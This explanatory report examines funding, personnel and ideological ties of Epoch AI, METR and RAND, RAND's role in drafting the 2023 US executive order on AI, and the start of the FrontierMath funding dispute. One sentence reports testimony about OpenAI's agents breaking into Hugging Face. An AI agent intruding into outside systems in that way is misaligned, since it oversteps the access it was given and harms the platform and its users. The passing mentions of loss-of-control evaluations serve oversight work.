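# Funding ties and neutrality disputes around Epoch AI, METR and RAND as advisers on AI policy

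## What Epoch AI, METR and RAND do, and who pays for them

Epoch AI, METR and RAND are nonprofit research organisations that supply governments with data and advice on artificial intelligence. Officials turn to them because AI companies hold most of the information about what advanced models can do, how fast they improve and how well their safeguards work. An outside organisation can help only if officials believe it is independent of the companies it measures and of donors who want a particular policy. Critics have accused all three of lacking that independence. The disputes concern RAND's part in a 2023 US executive order on AI, OpenAI's initially undisclosed funding of an Epoch AI project, the terms on which companies let METR test their models, and the donors and personal connections that link the three to one another and to the AI industry.

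Much of the argument depends on what "conflict of interest" means. Here it means a tie that could bias a judgement, or lead a reasonable outsider to trust that judgement less, whether or not any bias occurred. The definition is deliberately broad. A critic can show that a conflict exists without showing that any published number is wrong, and much of the disagreement comes from people confusing the two.

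### The three organisations

Epoch AI publishes data on the growth of AI, covering the cost of training models, the electricity that training uses, the shortages that might slow the next generation, and current models' results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for scoring and comparing models. Its best-known benchmark is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems it developed for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, a page on its donors, clients and working rules, the organisation does not lobby or make policy recommendations. It does describe the consequences of policies. If a regulation applied only to models trained with more than some amount of computing power, for example, Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the rule would cover and add that keeping the number small will mean raising the threshold over time. Keeping its advice conditional in this way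 lets the organisation inform policy without recommending one. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology consulted Epoch AI in 2024 and 2025, and the EU AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing advanced AI models, did so in 2026.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies the most capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help, and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its safety claims. Some of its tests are pre-deployment evaluations, done before a model's public release and only if the company grants access. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes two such evaluations from 2026, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.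 METR's most influential measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. The study that introduced the measure found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years, according to METR's *Why donate?*. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

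METR began as ARC Evals, a team that tested models at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit run by the researcher Paul Christiano. According to Wikipedia, Beth Barnes set up the team in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, where she had worked on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, and it took the name METR on 4 December. Between those dates, it published a description of "responsible scaling policies", under which a company ties its safeguards to the measured abilities of its models. Many developers have since adopted such policies, so METR sometimes reviews how companies behave under a type of policy it helped to invent.

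RAND, which dates from 1948, is older and far larger than Epoch AI and METR. Its researchers work on defence, health care, education and much else. Its closest link to government is its four federally funded research and development centres, independent bodies that produce studies for the departments that sponsor them. RAND runs three for the Defense Department and one, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, for the Department of Homeland Security. Jason Matheny, who previously held senior technology and security posts in the Biden White House, has been RAND's president since July 2022. Under him, RAND has expanded its work on AI, including a framework for protecting AI systems that RAND (2025) highlighted in its 2024 annual report. It also works with METR on Canary, a project that develops tests for dangerous capabilities. METR examines whether models can act autonomously, and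 RAND concentrates on whether people could misuse them.

### Income since 2022

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the most important donor to Epoch AI and to RAND's AI work. It had directed more than $4 billion by June 2025 to causes ranging from global health to farm animal welfare, according to Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving*. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. One of Coefficient Giving's standing programmes is "Potential risks from advanced AI".

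The table lists its grants to Epoch AI and its AI-related gifts to RAND by award date, along with the two large sums METR has announced.

| Recipient | Date | Payer | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,960,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $188,558 | General support |
| Epoch AI | April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $6,922,565 | General support |
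| Epoch AI | April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $4,132,488 | General support |
| Epoch AI | March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| Epoch AI | April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $8,500,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 | Computing budget |
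| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 | General support |
| RAND | April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $5,500,000 | Technology policy training; research fund |
| RAND | October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $10,500,000 | The same, plus graduate school and China centre |
| RAND | April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,500,000 | Technology policy training; research fund |
| RAND | July 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $5,000,000 | Emerging technology initiatives |
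| RAND | August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| RAND | May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2,500,000 | Training, research fund, graduate school, China centre |
| METR | October 2024 | Audacious Project | about $17 million | METR's share of Canary |
| METR | August 2026 | Various donors | about $71 million | Commitments from the previous six months |

Epoch AI's nine grants from Coefficient Giving total $47.8 million. The October 2026 grant is nearly as large as the other eight combined ($25.1 million). Epoch AI gives figures for about $2.2 million in other gifts, from donors such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Coefficient Giving therefore accounts for roughly 96% of the disclosed total. Its share of Epoch AI's whole income must be lower, because the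 organisation leaves out gifts under $70,000, puts no figure on a grant from Schmidt Sciences, and publishes no amounts for its work with clients.

That client list matters as much as the donors, because it includes companies whose models Epoch AI ranks. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 it audited the benchmark's data and built a verifier for a companion set of open problems. It wrote a joint report with Google DeepMind, evaluated models for the company, and tested an "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026. It also evaluated models for xAI in 2025 and ran a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. The public-sector clients include the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency as well as the British and EU bodies. The list also includes two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, and METR, with which Epoch AI worked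 on a software engineering benchmark in 2025. The list is headed "collaborations and consultations", so some entries may involve little or no money, but Epoch AI reserves the right to omit engagements under $30,000, which suggests that most of them are paid.

Epoch AI says that it charges at least what industry consultants charge, so that donors do not subsidise a company's research, and that any profit goes mainly into its public work. Before taking a project it asks six questions, including whether it will have full editorial independence over whatever it can publish. It presents this as one factor in choosing partners, alongside whether the price is good and whether the partner can teach it something, which is a weaker commitment than a fixed rule.

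Epoch AI also holds part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. Its reasoning is that these stocks would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it is awkward that Epoch AI's reserves grow when investors expect rapid progress in AI, since investors are among the people who buy its analysis.

It is harder to judge how much RAND depends on Open Philanthropy, because the share changes with the total used. The six AI gifts in the table come to $32 million, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy wrote of one $2.5 million gift that it had "been impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security" and believed RAND would put the money to great use. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Matheny spent the first instalment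 on a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers would need. Half a year later, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a further $10.5 million also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China. Open Philanthropy also recommended $14 million for RAND's work on biosecurity, again at Matheny's discretion, which is not in the table because it falls outside the AI programme.

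These gifts are small relative to RAND's overall budget. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report total revenue of $510.7 million in fiscal 2024 and $555.7 million in fiscal 2025 (the fiscal year runs from October to September). Four of the AI gifts, worth $24 million in total, are dated to fiscal 2024 and equal a little under 5% of that year's revenue. The only gift dated to fiscal 2025 equals less than 0.5% of that year's revenue. RAND's main funder is the US government, which supplied 92% of its US contract and grant revenue in 2025. RAND therefore also depends on the government it advises, though critics of its AI work seldom mention this.

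Most of the federal money, however, pays for studies that an agency has ordered. To start a new line of research, RAND's president needs money that isn't tied to such orders, and RAND has much less of that. It reported $32.7 million in contributions, meaning gifts, in fiscal 2024. RAND's accounts don't show whether the four AI gifts were recorded there in that year, but if they were, they made up almost three quarters of the total. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of US grantmakers' tax returns, lists $39.3 million from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024, out of $50 million from all 39 recorded funders since 2020. The next largest funder, Columbia University, gave $3 million. The Good Ventures total seems to include biosecurity money, and the filings don't cover government contracts, but Good Ventures was by far RAND's largest philanthropic funder in those years.

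That may have changed since. Contributions to RAND almost tripled in fiscal 2025, to $96.7 million, while Open Philanthropy's known AI gift for the year was only $2.5 million. On 30 September 2025, one donor, whom RAND does not name, accounted for about 68% (roughly $35 million) of the contributions RAND had yet to collect.

METR has drawn its money from elsewhere. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a scheme at TED, the conference organisation, that pools large donors' giving. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) gives the total for Canary, its joint project with RAND, as about $38 million, with about $17 million for METR. The Audacious Project's funding group includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, none of them mainly an AI funder. RAND's *Canary* mentions extra support from RAND's discretionary research funds.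 Open Philanthropy's gifts to Matheny were also discretionary, so some of that money may have reached Canary, but RAND gives no breakdown by donor.

On 14 August 2026, METR announced $71 million in commitments, which it had raised in six months. That is four times its Audacious share and more than Epoch AI has ever received from Coefficient Giving, though the promised money may arrive over years. METR now names among its supporters the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Coefficient Giving is not on the list, although the list ends with "many others". Some of the money is public. Britain's AI Security Institute is a supporter, and the European AI Office pays for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

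METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does accept "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and its own engineering. Tokens are the units in which companies measure and bill the use of their models. METR does not put a price on the free tokens. An agent working for hours on a hard task uses a great many, though, and an evaluator without free tokens would have to buy them or run fewer tests.

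METR has tightened its rules on gifts from company staff. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. The post listed this and free access to models as examples of the "conflicting incentives" from which METR was not immune. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The fundraising post also explained that METR needs so much money because judging companies' increasingly technical safety arguments requires hiring people those companies also want, whose pay has soared. Competition from the companies therefore raises METR's costs, although they contribute nothing towards its salaries.

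### Four kinds of tie

Financial ties are the most visible links between these organisations and the people with a stake in their findings. They consist of grants, fees, gifts in kind such as free tokens, and investments, since a shareholder gains when the price rises.

Evaluators also depend on companies for access to unreleased models and confidential documents, which a company can stop providing. An evaluator that will need access again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company doesn't pay it. This affects METR most, because it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer shares it. RAND's work on government depends in a similar way on the confidence of officials.

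Personnel ties arise when people move between an adviser and the bodies it studies, advises or depends on. Barnes came to evaluation from OpenAI, as did the economist Tom Cunningham, a former data scientist there. METR reported his arrival in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Matheny moved to RAND from the White House, which RAND later advised. People who make such moves bring loyalties and friendships, but also knowledge, and an evaluator with no one who had trained a large model would be independent but not very useful.

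A donor, a researcher and an official can be tied by a shared outlook, without any payment or job change, when they already agree on what matters. In this case they usually agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation, funds much of the work on that danger and has drawn many people into it. METR says openly that humanity "could lose control" of AI systems more capable than people. Epoch AI describes its staff as split on whether progress in AI will be good for the world, and itself as neutral. This tie is the hardest to assess, because a belief that many people share may simply be correct. Disclosure does little about it, because an organisation can publish a list of donors but has no comparable way to publish the assumptions it shares with them and with officials.

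### Influence over questions and influence over answers

Any of these funding ties can affect what an organization chooses to study or what its studies find. Confusing the two has made the disputes worse than they need to be.

Funders commonly influence which questions these organisations study, and mostly do so openly. RAND says its research topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". When Coefficient Giving pays Epoch AI $2.74 million to track data centres, that money does not go to research on another subject. This influence can tilt a policy debate without making the resulting figures false, since officials with excellent data on one danger and none on another will tend to legislate about the first.

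The more serious charge is that funders influence findings, which the organisations deny. RAND states in its standard notice, printed for example in *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, that its findings "do not necessarily reflect the policy preferences or interests" of clients, donors or supporters. Epoch AI says it can always state what it believes to be true, whoever paid for the research. Funders probably rarely rewrite conclusions. Two subtler kinds of influence seem more likely. A researcher may soften a finding without being asked, with the next grant or round of access in mind. Or a funder may pick people who already tend to agree with it, so that it has no need to interfere.

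In 2014 a new Vermont law required a report on legalising marijuana but set aside no money for it. The state found $20,000, RAND's Beau Kilmer thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000, and Good Ventures paid the remaining $103,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* lists "the potential for influencing the policy in Vermont and beyond" among the reasons for the grant. The state had already chosen the question, and the grant page contains no sign that the foundation sought a particular conclusion. The money changed who wrote the report and how thorough it could be. The funder gained influence by improving the evidence on a subject it cared about, and the most favourable reading of the later AI gifts is that they work the same way.

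A critic can show that donors shape the questions with little more than the grant lists above. Showing that donors shape the answers requires drafts that changed after a funder saw them, contract terms that allow such changes, withheld results, or errors that repeatedly favour the same side. A finding that goes against the supposed bias is evidence against it. METR, whose supporters include many people who expect AI to advance fast, ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools were helping them. One such result cannot show that an organisation is unbiased, but it is the right sort of evidence to look for.

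## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI, 2023 to 2025

The argument about RAND began with government staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the report in Fortune. Senator Chuck Schumer was then leading the Senate's inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three main allies on the subject, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on the House Science Committee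 and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a government office borrow a specialist from a university or nonprofit, which usually keeps paying the specialist's salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funds, places AI specialists in federal agencies and in Washington think tanks, including RAND. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, sat on Horizon's board in 2024.

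Politico's critics feared that a network preoccupied with AI's long-term dangers would draw Congress away from rules on present harms, which would bind technology companies sooner. They did not accuse the fellows of taking orders. Their concern was which questions get attention, and the evidence about who paid the fellows and where they worked fitted it. A few days later, Matsakis (2023) reported in Semafor, in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, that several well-funded AI policy groups had sprung up in the capital, most of them linked to effective altruism. So reporters were already looking for this network when President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October.

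### What section 4 required

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) covers discrimination, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The dispute about RAND concerns section 4, on safety and security, and mostly section 4.2, which specified what companies had to report.

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start demanding information under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The demands applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected training from attackers, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and how the weights were guarded.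 They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance for those tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication or the use of software "to influence real or virtual events".

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order's reporting requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so a modest laboratory could reach it.

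Owners of large computing clusters had to report too, whether or not they trained models. They had to disclose a cluster's existence, location and total computing power if its machines sat in one data centre, had fast links between them and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model.

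Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Section 4.4 called for standards for screening the orders and customers of companies that make DNA to order, and it required federally funded life scientists to buy only from suppliers that followed those standards.

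Nothing in section 4.2 let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model. Companies only had to provide information.

### The recording and RAND's reply

In mid-December 2023, Politico published a second report, based on a recording of an internal RAND meeting held days before Biden signed the order. In the recording, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. Politico also reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and some of his colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, mostly for section 4. Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, gave "senior information scientist" as his title in testimony that September.

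A RAND spokesperson described its contribution to the order as initial recommendations for some of the provisions. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday described the organization's job as doing research on important topics and sharing it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

An AI researcher who criticised RAND in Politico's report described its role in almost the same words as RAND did. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, quotes the researcher's complaint that RAND was "serving as the initial recommender for key provisions" when it should only have helped the administration draft and carry out its own priorities. In the researcher's view, this went beyond technical assistance and became an "influence operation". The two sides roughly agreed on what RAND had done but disagreed about how much influence it had. RAND thought the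 word "initial" made its role sound small, because officials revised and approved what followed. The researcher thought the first draft had the most influence, and I think this is the better argument in general, since people who edit a text tend to keep its structure. But it assumes that RAND went first. If the White House had already decided to require reports on large models and then asked RAND for wording, RAND was doing what the researcher would have allowed.

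On 14 December 2023, members of the House Science Committee, led by its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its top Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST, which the order had put in charge of testing guidance. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) described the letter as a request for details on how NIST would fund and oversee its new AI Safety Institute. Two weeks later, DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the same letter as a warning about RAND. The letter went out a day before Politico published its report on the order, so it cannot have been a reaction to that report. Committee members may have had RAND in mind as a possible recipient of NIST's funding for AI safety research, but the letter is weak evidence that Congress objected to RAND's work on the order.

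### Senator Cruz's letter

The main political attack came from Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and the senior minority member of the Senate Commerce Committee. In July 2024 he wrote to four agencies about staff borrowed under the 1970 act. The committee's release announcing the inquiry, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024), objects that agencies need not report such loans to the government's personnel office. An agency can therefore get expert staff free and with little scrutiny. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) noted that government watchdogs had praised the staffing programme.

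On 13 September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He argued that RAND had played an "outsized role" in drafting the order, that it had ties to AI companies that stood to gain, and that it had earlier helped the administration censor speech online. He asked RAND to provide, by 27 September, a detailed account of its part in the order, the names of everyone who had worked on it, and a list of its federal contracts on misinformation and AI. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), he also asked for a list of meetings. No answer from RAND appears to be public, and Cruz, as a senator in the minority, could not compel one.

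Several of Cruz's claims were accurate, including that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for its AI work in 2023 and that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. Others, including the most damaging one, were wrong or out of date.

Cruz told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Matheny had left it nine months earlier, in December 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They can choose some of the company's directors, and under the original plan they would choose a majority within four years. Cruz's only source was Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which named Matheny among the first trustees in September 2023. It also says that trustees serve one-year terms, so Cruz should have checked a year later whether Matheny was still a trustee. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, quotes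 Anthropic's notice that he stepped down "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. An organisation chart of the company by Pasricha (2025), in *Anthropic*, updated in November 2025, still shows Matheny as a trustee. Anthropic's notice is much better evidence because it is dated and gives a reason for his departure, while a chart covering 64 people could easily contain an old entry.

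Correcting the date helps Matheny less than it might seem. Anthropic announced the trustees on 19 September 2023, and Biden signed the order on 30 October. For at least those six weeks, Matheny led an organisation that was helping to write rules for AI developers while he held a position of trust at one of them. Trustees had no financial stake, and the rules would have burdened Anthropic, so it is hard to see how he would have gained. But a conflict of interest can exist without gain, and Anthropic's notice suggests that Matheny or the company saw the problem too. Cruz's case would have been stronger if he had written about 2023 in the past tense.

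Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. That is false, because its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. But Cruz missed a real link to Anthropic through Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy official who recommended gifts to RAND and was on Anthropic's board in April 2023. Muehlhauser disclosed his board seat in a blog post and added that he held no shares and took no pay.

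Cruz cited Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, as an example of a tie to OpenAI. She is an odd example to support his argument that RAND served the company, because a news story in his footnotes is about former OpenAI directors warning against letting AI companies govern themselves.

The charge of censorship has the least to do with RAND's work on the order. Cruz cited two Homeland Security contracts with RAND on misinformation, a RAND report on the metaverse, and a 2024 RAND paper on generative AI that suggested basic requirements for content moderation. These show that RAND studied false information online and sometimes favoured rules about it. The reporting rules in section 4.2 concern weapons, hacking, self-replication and computing power, and their closest link to speech is the phrase about tests on influencing events. Another part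 of section 4 deals with content. It calls for a study of ways to label and detect AI-generated material and to block sexual images of children, but none of the recommendations that Cruz traced to RAND concerns that part.

### Six recommendations compared with the order

Cruz's most testable claim was that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" a senior RAND official had given Congress. The official was Alstott, who made the recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic announced its trustees. The table compares each recommendation with the order's text.

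| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Owners report large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips), secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second; no security rule for clusters; planned checks cover only foreign cloud customers | Partial |
| Developers of powerful models (for example, above 10^26 operations) must keep them secure | Developers above 10^26 operations describe their security to the government | Same threshold, weaker duty |
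| Independent reviewers assess these models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests; nobody can hold a model back | Mostly missing |
| Companies and government get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Sections 4.1 to 4.4 create an advisory board but no safe harbour | Missing |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of DNA-making machines must check their customers | Standards encourage sellers of DNA to screen customers; federal research money depends on using such sellers; no mention of machines | Partial |
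| Sellers must screen all synthetic DNA above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) for danger | Standards for screening dangerous sequences, with the same funding condition and no set length | Partial |

Section 4 covered five of the six subjects in some form but adopted none of the recommendations in full, so Cruz's "all six" is an overstatement. Where the two texts differ, the order is nearly always weaker. The biggest difference is in independent assessment, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, with models held back until their makers had fixed any problems, whereas the order only called for companies' own results.

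Alstott's example of a cluster that should be reported was 10,000 advanced chips. The order set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading chip of 2023, at the precision commonly used for training. Far fewer owners would therefore have had to report than under Alstott's proposal.

The similarities are still too specific to be chance. Both texts use the figure of 10^26 operations, and both combine reports on clusters, checks on cloud customers, model security and DNA screening in one programme. RAND admits that the people who wrote the two texts talked to each other.

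The shared threshold is also some evidence against Cruz's claim that the order protected established companies. Alstott described 10^26 operations as several times more than any existing system had used, so the rule applied to the largest developers' next models and not to small competitors. A critic could reasonably worry that reporting was a first step towards licences, which would favour companies with big legal departments, but that objection concerns a later policy.

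### Where the ideas came from

If RAND staff drafted parts of section 4, that would be enough to explain the overlap. It is still unclear whether the ideas came from RAND, its donor or the officials who received the drafts.

Before joining RAND, Alstott had worked on technology and national security at the National Security Council and in the White House science office. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that he gave the House Science Committee, Matheny had led policy on the same subjects at both, after directing the intelligence agencies' research arm and founding Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The overlap between RAND's concerns and the White House's could have arisen because the two men brought the White House's existing concerns to RAND, or because they used old contacts to take RAND's concerns to the White House.

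The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) adds evidence from freedom-of-information requests. While at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 act to help shape the administration's AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. But the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary, so taxpayers bore the cost. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

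The Examiner's main example of a policy that pleased the donors' circle was the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which Buchanan helped design and Anthropic later defended. This example doesn't fit the theory of Open Philanthropy's influence well. Muehlhauser, its lead official for AI governance, deliberately left export controls on hardware off his list in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) because he saw "both pros and cons" in them, though he thought they might be a necessary complement to some of his ideas.

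Muehlhauser's list is a better test of the donor's influence than Alstott's testimony. He published it in April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND, and described the ideas as his own and not his employer's. If the order followed the donor's wishes, it should resemble the list. Section 4 of the order partly matches four of the twelve ideas. Muehlhauser wanted the government to license large clusters and the development of the most advanced models, impose strict security on those models, and require testing that included an independent auditor. In each case the order required only reports. It also called for work on ways to test models, which overlaps a little with his idea of funding safety research. Sections 4.1 to 4.4 contain nothing on his proposals for export controls on models, security features built into chips, an antitrust exemption for companies that work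 together on safety, reporting of AI incidents, developers' legal liability, or a way to shut down large training runs quickly.

Muehlhauser's list is closer to Alstott's testimony than to the order. It has rough counterparts to all four of Alstott's recommendations on AI, which covered computing clusters, security, independent testing, and legal protection for sharing safety problems. It has none for his two recommendations on DNA, although Open Philanthropy had a separate programme on biosecurity. An Open Philanthropy official and a researcher at RAND, which it funded, therefore held similar views, and the White House adopted the mildest parts of them.

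That still doesn't show that the donor passed its views to RAND. Muehlhauser wrote that none of the ideas were original to him and that experts were already drafting details for most of them. Many people working on AI risk in 2023 would have produced a similar list. Open Philanthropy may also have backed someone who already agreed with it. Comparing RAND's positions before and after the first gift would not settle the matter, because Open Philanthropy had already been funding Matheny's previous organisation since 2019.

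### Ordinary help or donor influence

It would be natural for officials to ask one of RAND's federally funded centres for technical wording on computing thresholds. Federal procurement rules give such centres unusual access to government information and in return require them to stay free of organisational conflicts of interest. It is hard to know how often these centres draft text for presidential orders, because White House drafts seldom become public. Even RAND's critic accepted that it was legitimate to help an administration draft its own policy.

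RAND usually relies on peer review, disclosure of who funded its published research, and screening of projects for conflicts of interest. These safeguards do not cover this kind of work very well. Alstott's testimony carried a notice that it was not a research publication and that the opinions were his alone. Draft language sent privately to officials would presumably not be reviewed either, and it would have no place to name a funder.

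It is unclear who paid for the time RAND staff spent on the order. If an agency commissioned the work through one of the federal centres, there should be a contract and a government sponsor, and Open Philanthropy's gifts would be less relevant. If Matheny paid for it from discretionary gifts, a private donor was subsidising the drafting of federal rules, even if it never saw the drafts. Cruz requested the names of RAND staff whose pay came from another organisation, but that request would not have covered staff whom RAND itself paid out of gift money.

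Dated drafts would show whether officials or RAND first proposed the reporting rules, and when the 10^26 figure appeared. Emails could show whether anyone at Open Philanthropy saw the text and whether it changed afterwards. No such drafts or emails are public. RAND wrote part of the order's most contested section while it took large gifts from a donor with similar views, and its president was also a trustee of a company the rules would cover. These facts amount to a conflict of interest and justified asking for the drafts, but they do not show that the donor decided what went into them.

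### Repeal and partial return

One of the RAND papers Cruz attacked had warned that a new president could overturn the 2023 executive order, and had urged Congress to consider more permanent laws. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office, as Fortune (2025) reported. Three days later he signed an order calling for an AI action plan within 180 days, to be led by a small group that included the investor David Sacks. The repeal removed the basis for the reporting rules before they had been in force long enough to show whether they were useful.

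The repeal was also a rough test of whether only RAND and its donors had wanted the government to examine advanced models for dangers. The idea partly faded after their allies left the White House, but the AI Safety Institute at NIST survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it. By that May, Fortune (2026) was reporting that the administration had embraced AI oversight policies it once rejected. Trump then signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that deals with finding national security risks in models before their release. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that the order mostly extended existing industry practice to more federal agencies and did little to change what companies do. Still, an administration that owed nothing to Open Philanthropy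 had adopted a milder version of the same concern, which makes it less likely that the 2023 rules existed only because a donor wanted them.

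## OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath, November 2024 to January 2025

Eleven weeks after launching FrontierMath, Epoch AI described the main terms of its contract with OpenAI and apologised for not having explained them to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It did not publish the contract, so its own account is the main evidence for what OpenAI bought. Epoch AI's critics still had more information than RAND's critics, who never saw the drafts that RAND staff sent to the White House.

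### The problems and the people who wrote them

Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, often a whole number and sometimes a formula or a matrix. The model can run code as it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, puts about a quarter of the original set at the easier level of an international school olympiad, half at a middle level and a quarter at the hardest level.

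The problems had to be new because a model may recall the solution to a problem in its training data, which includes text from the internet. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch AI's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, an undated job advertisement, offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty, which Epoch AI expected to total about $10,000 a month. Writers had to keep questions and answers off any service that stores data on other companies' servers, including Slack, Discord and Google Drive, to prevent leaks into future models' training data. The advertisement mentions neither FrontierMath nor a sponsor, but the fees match those paid to FrontierMath's contributors.

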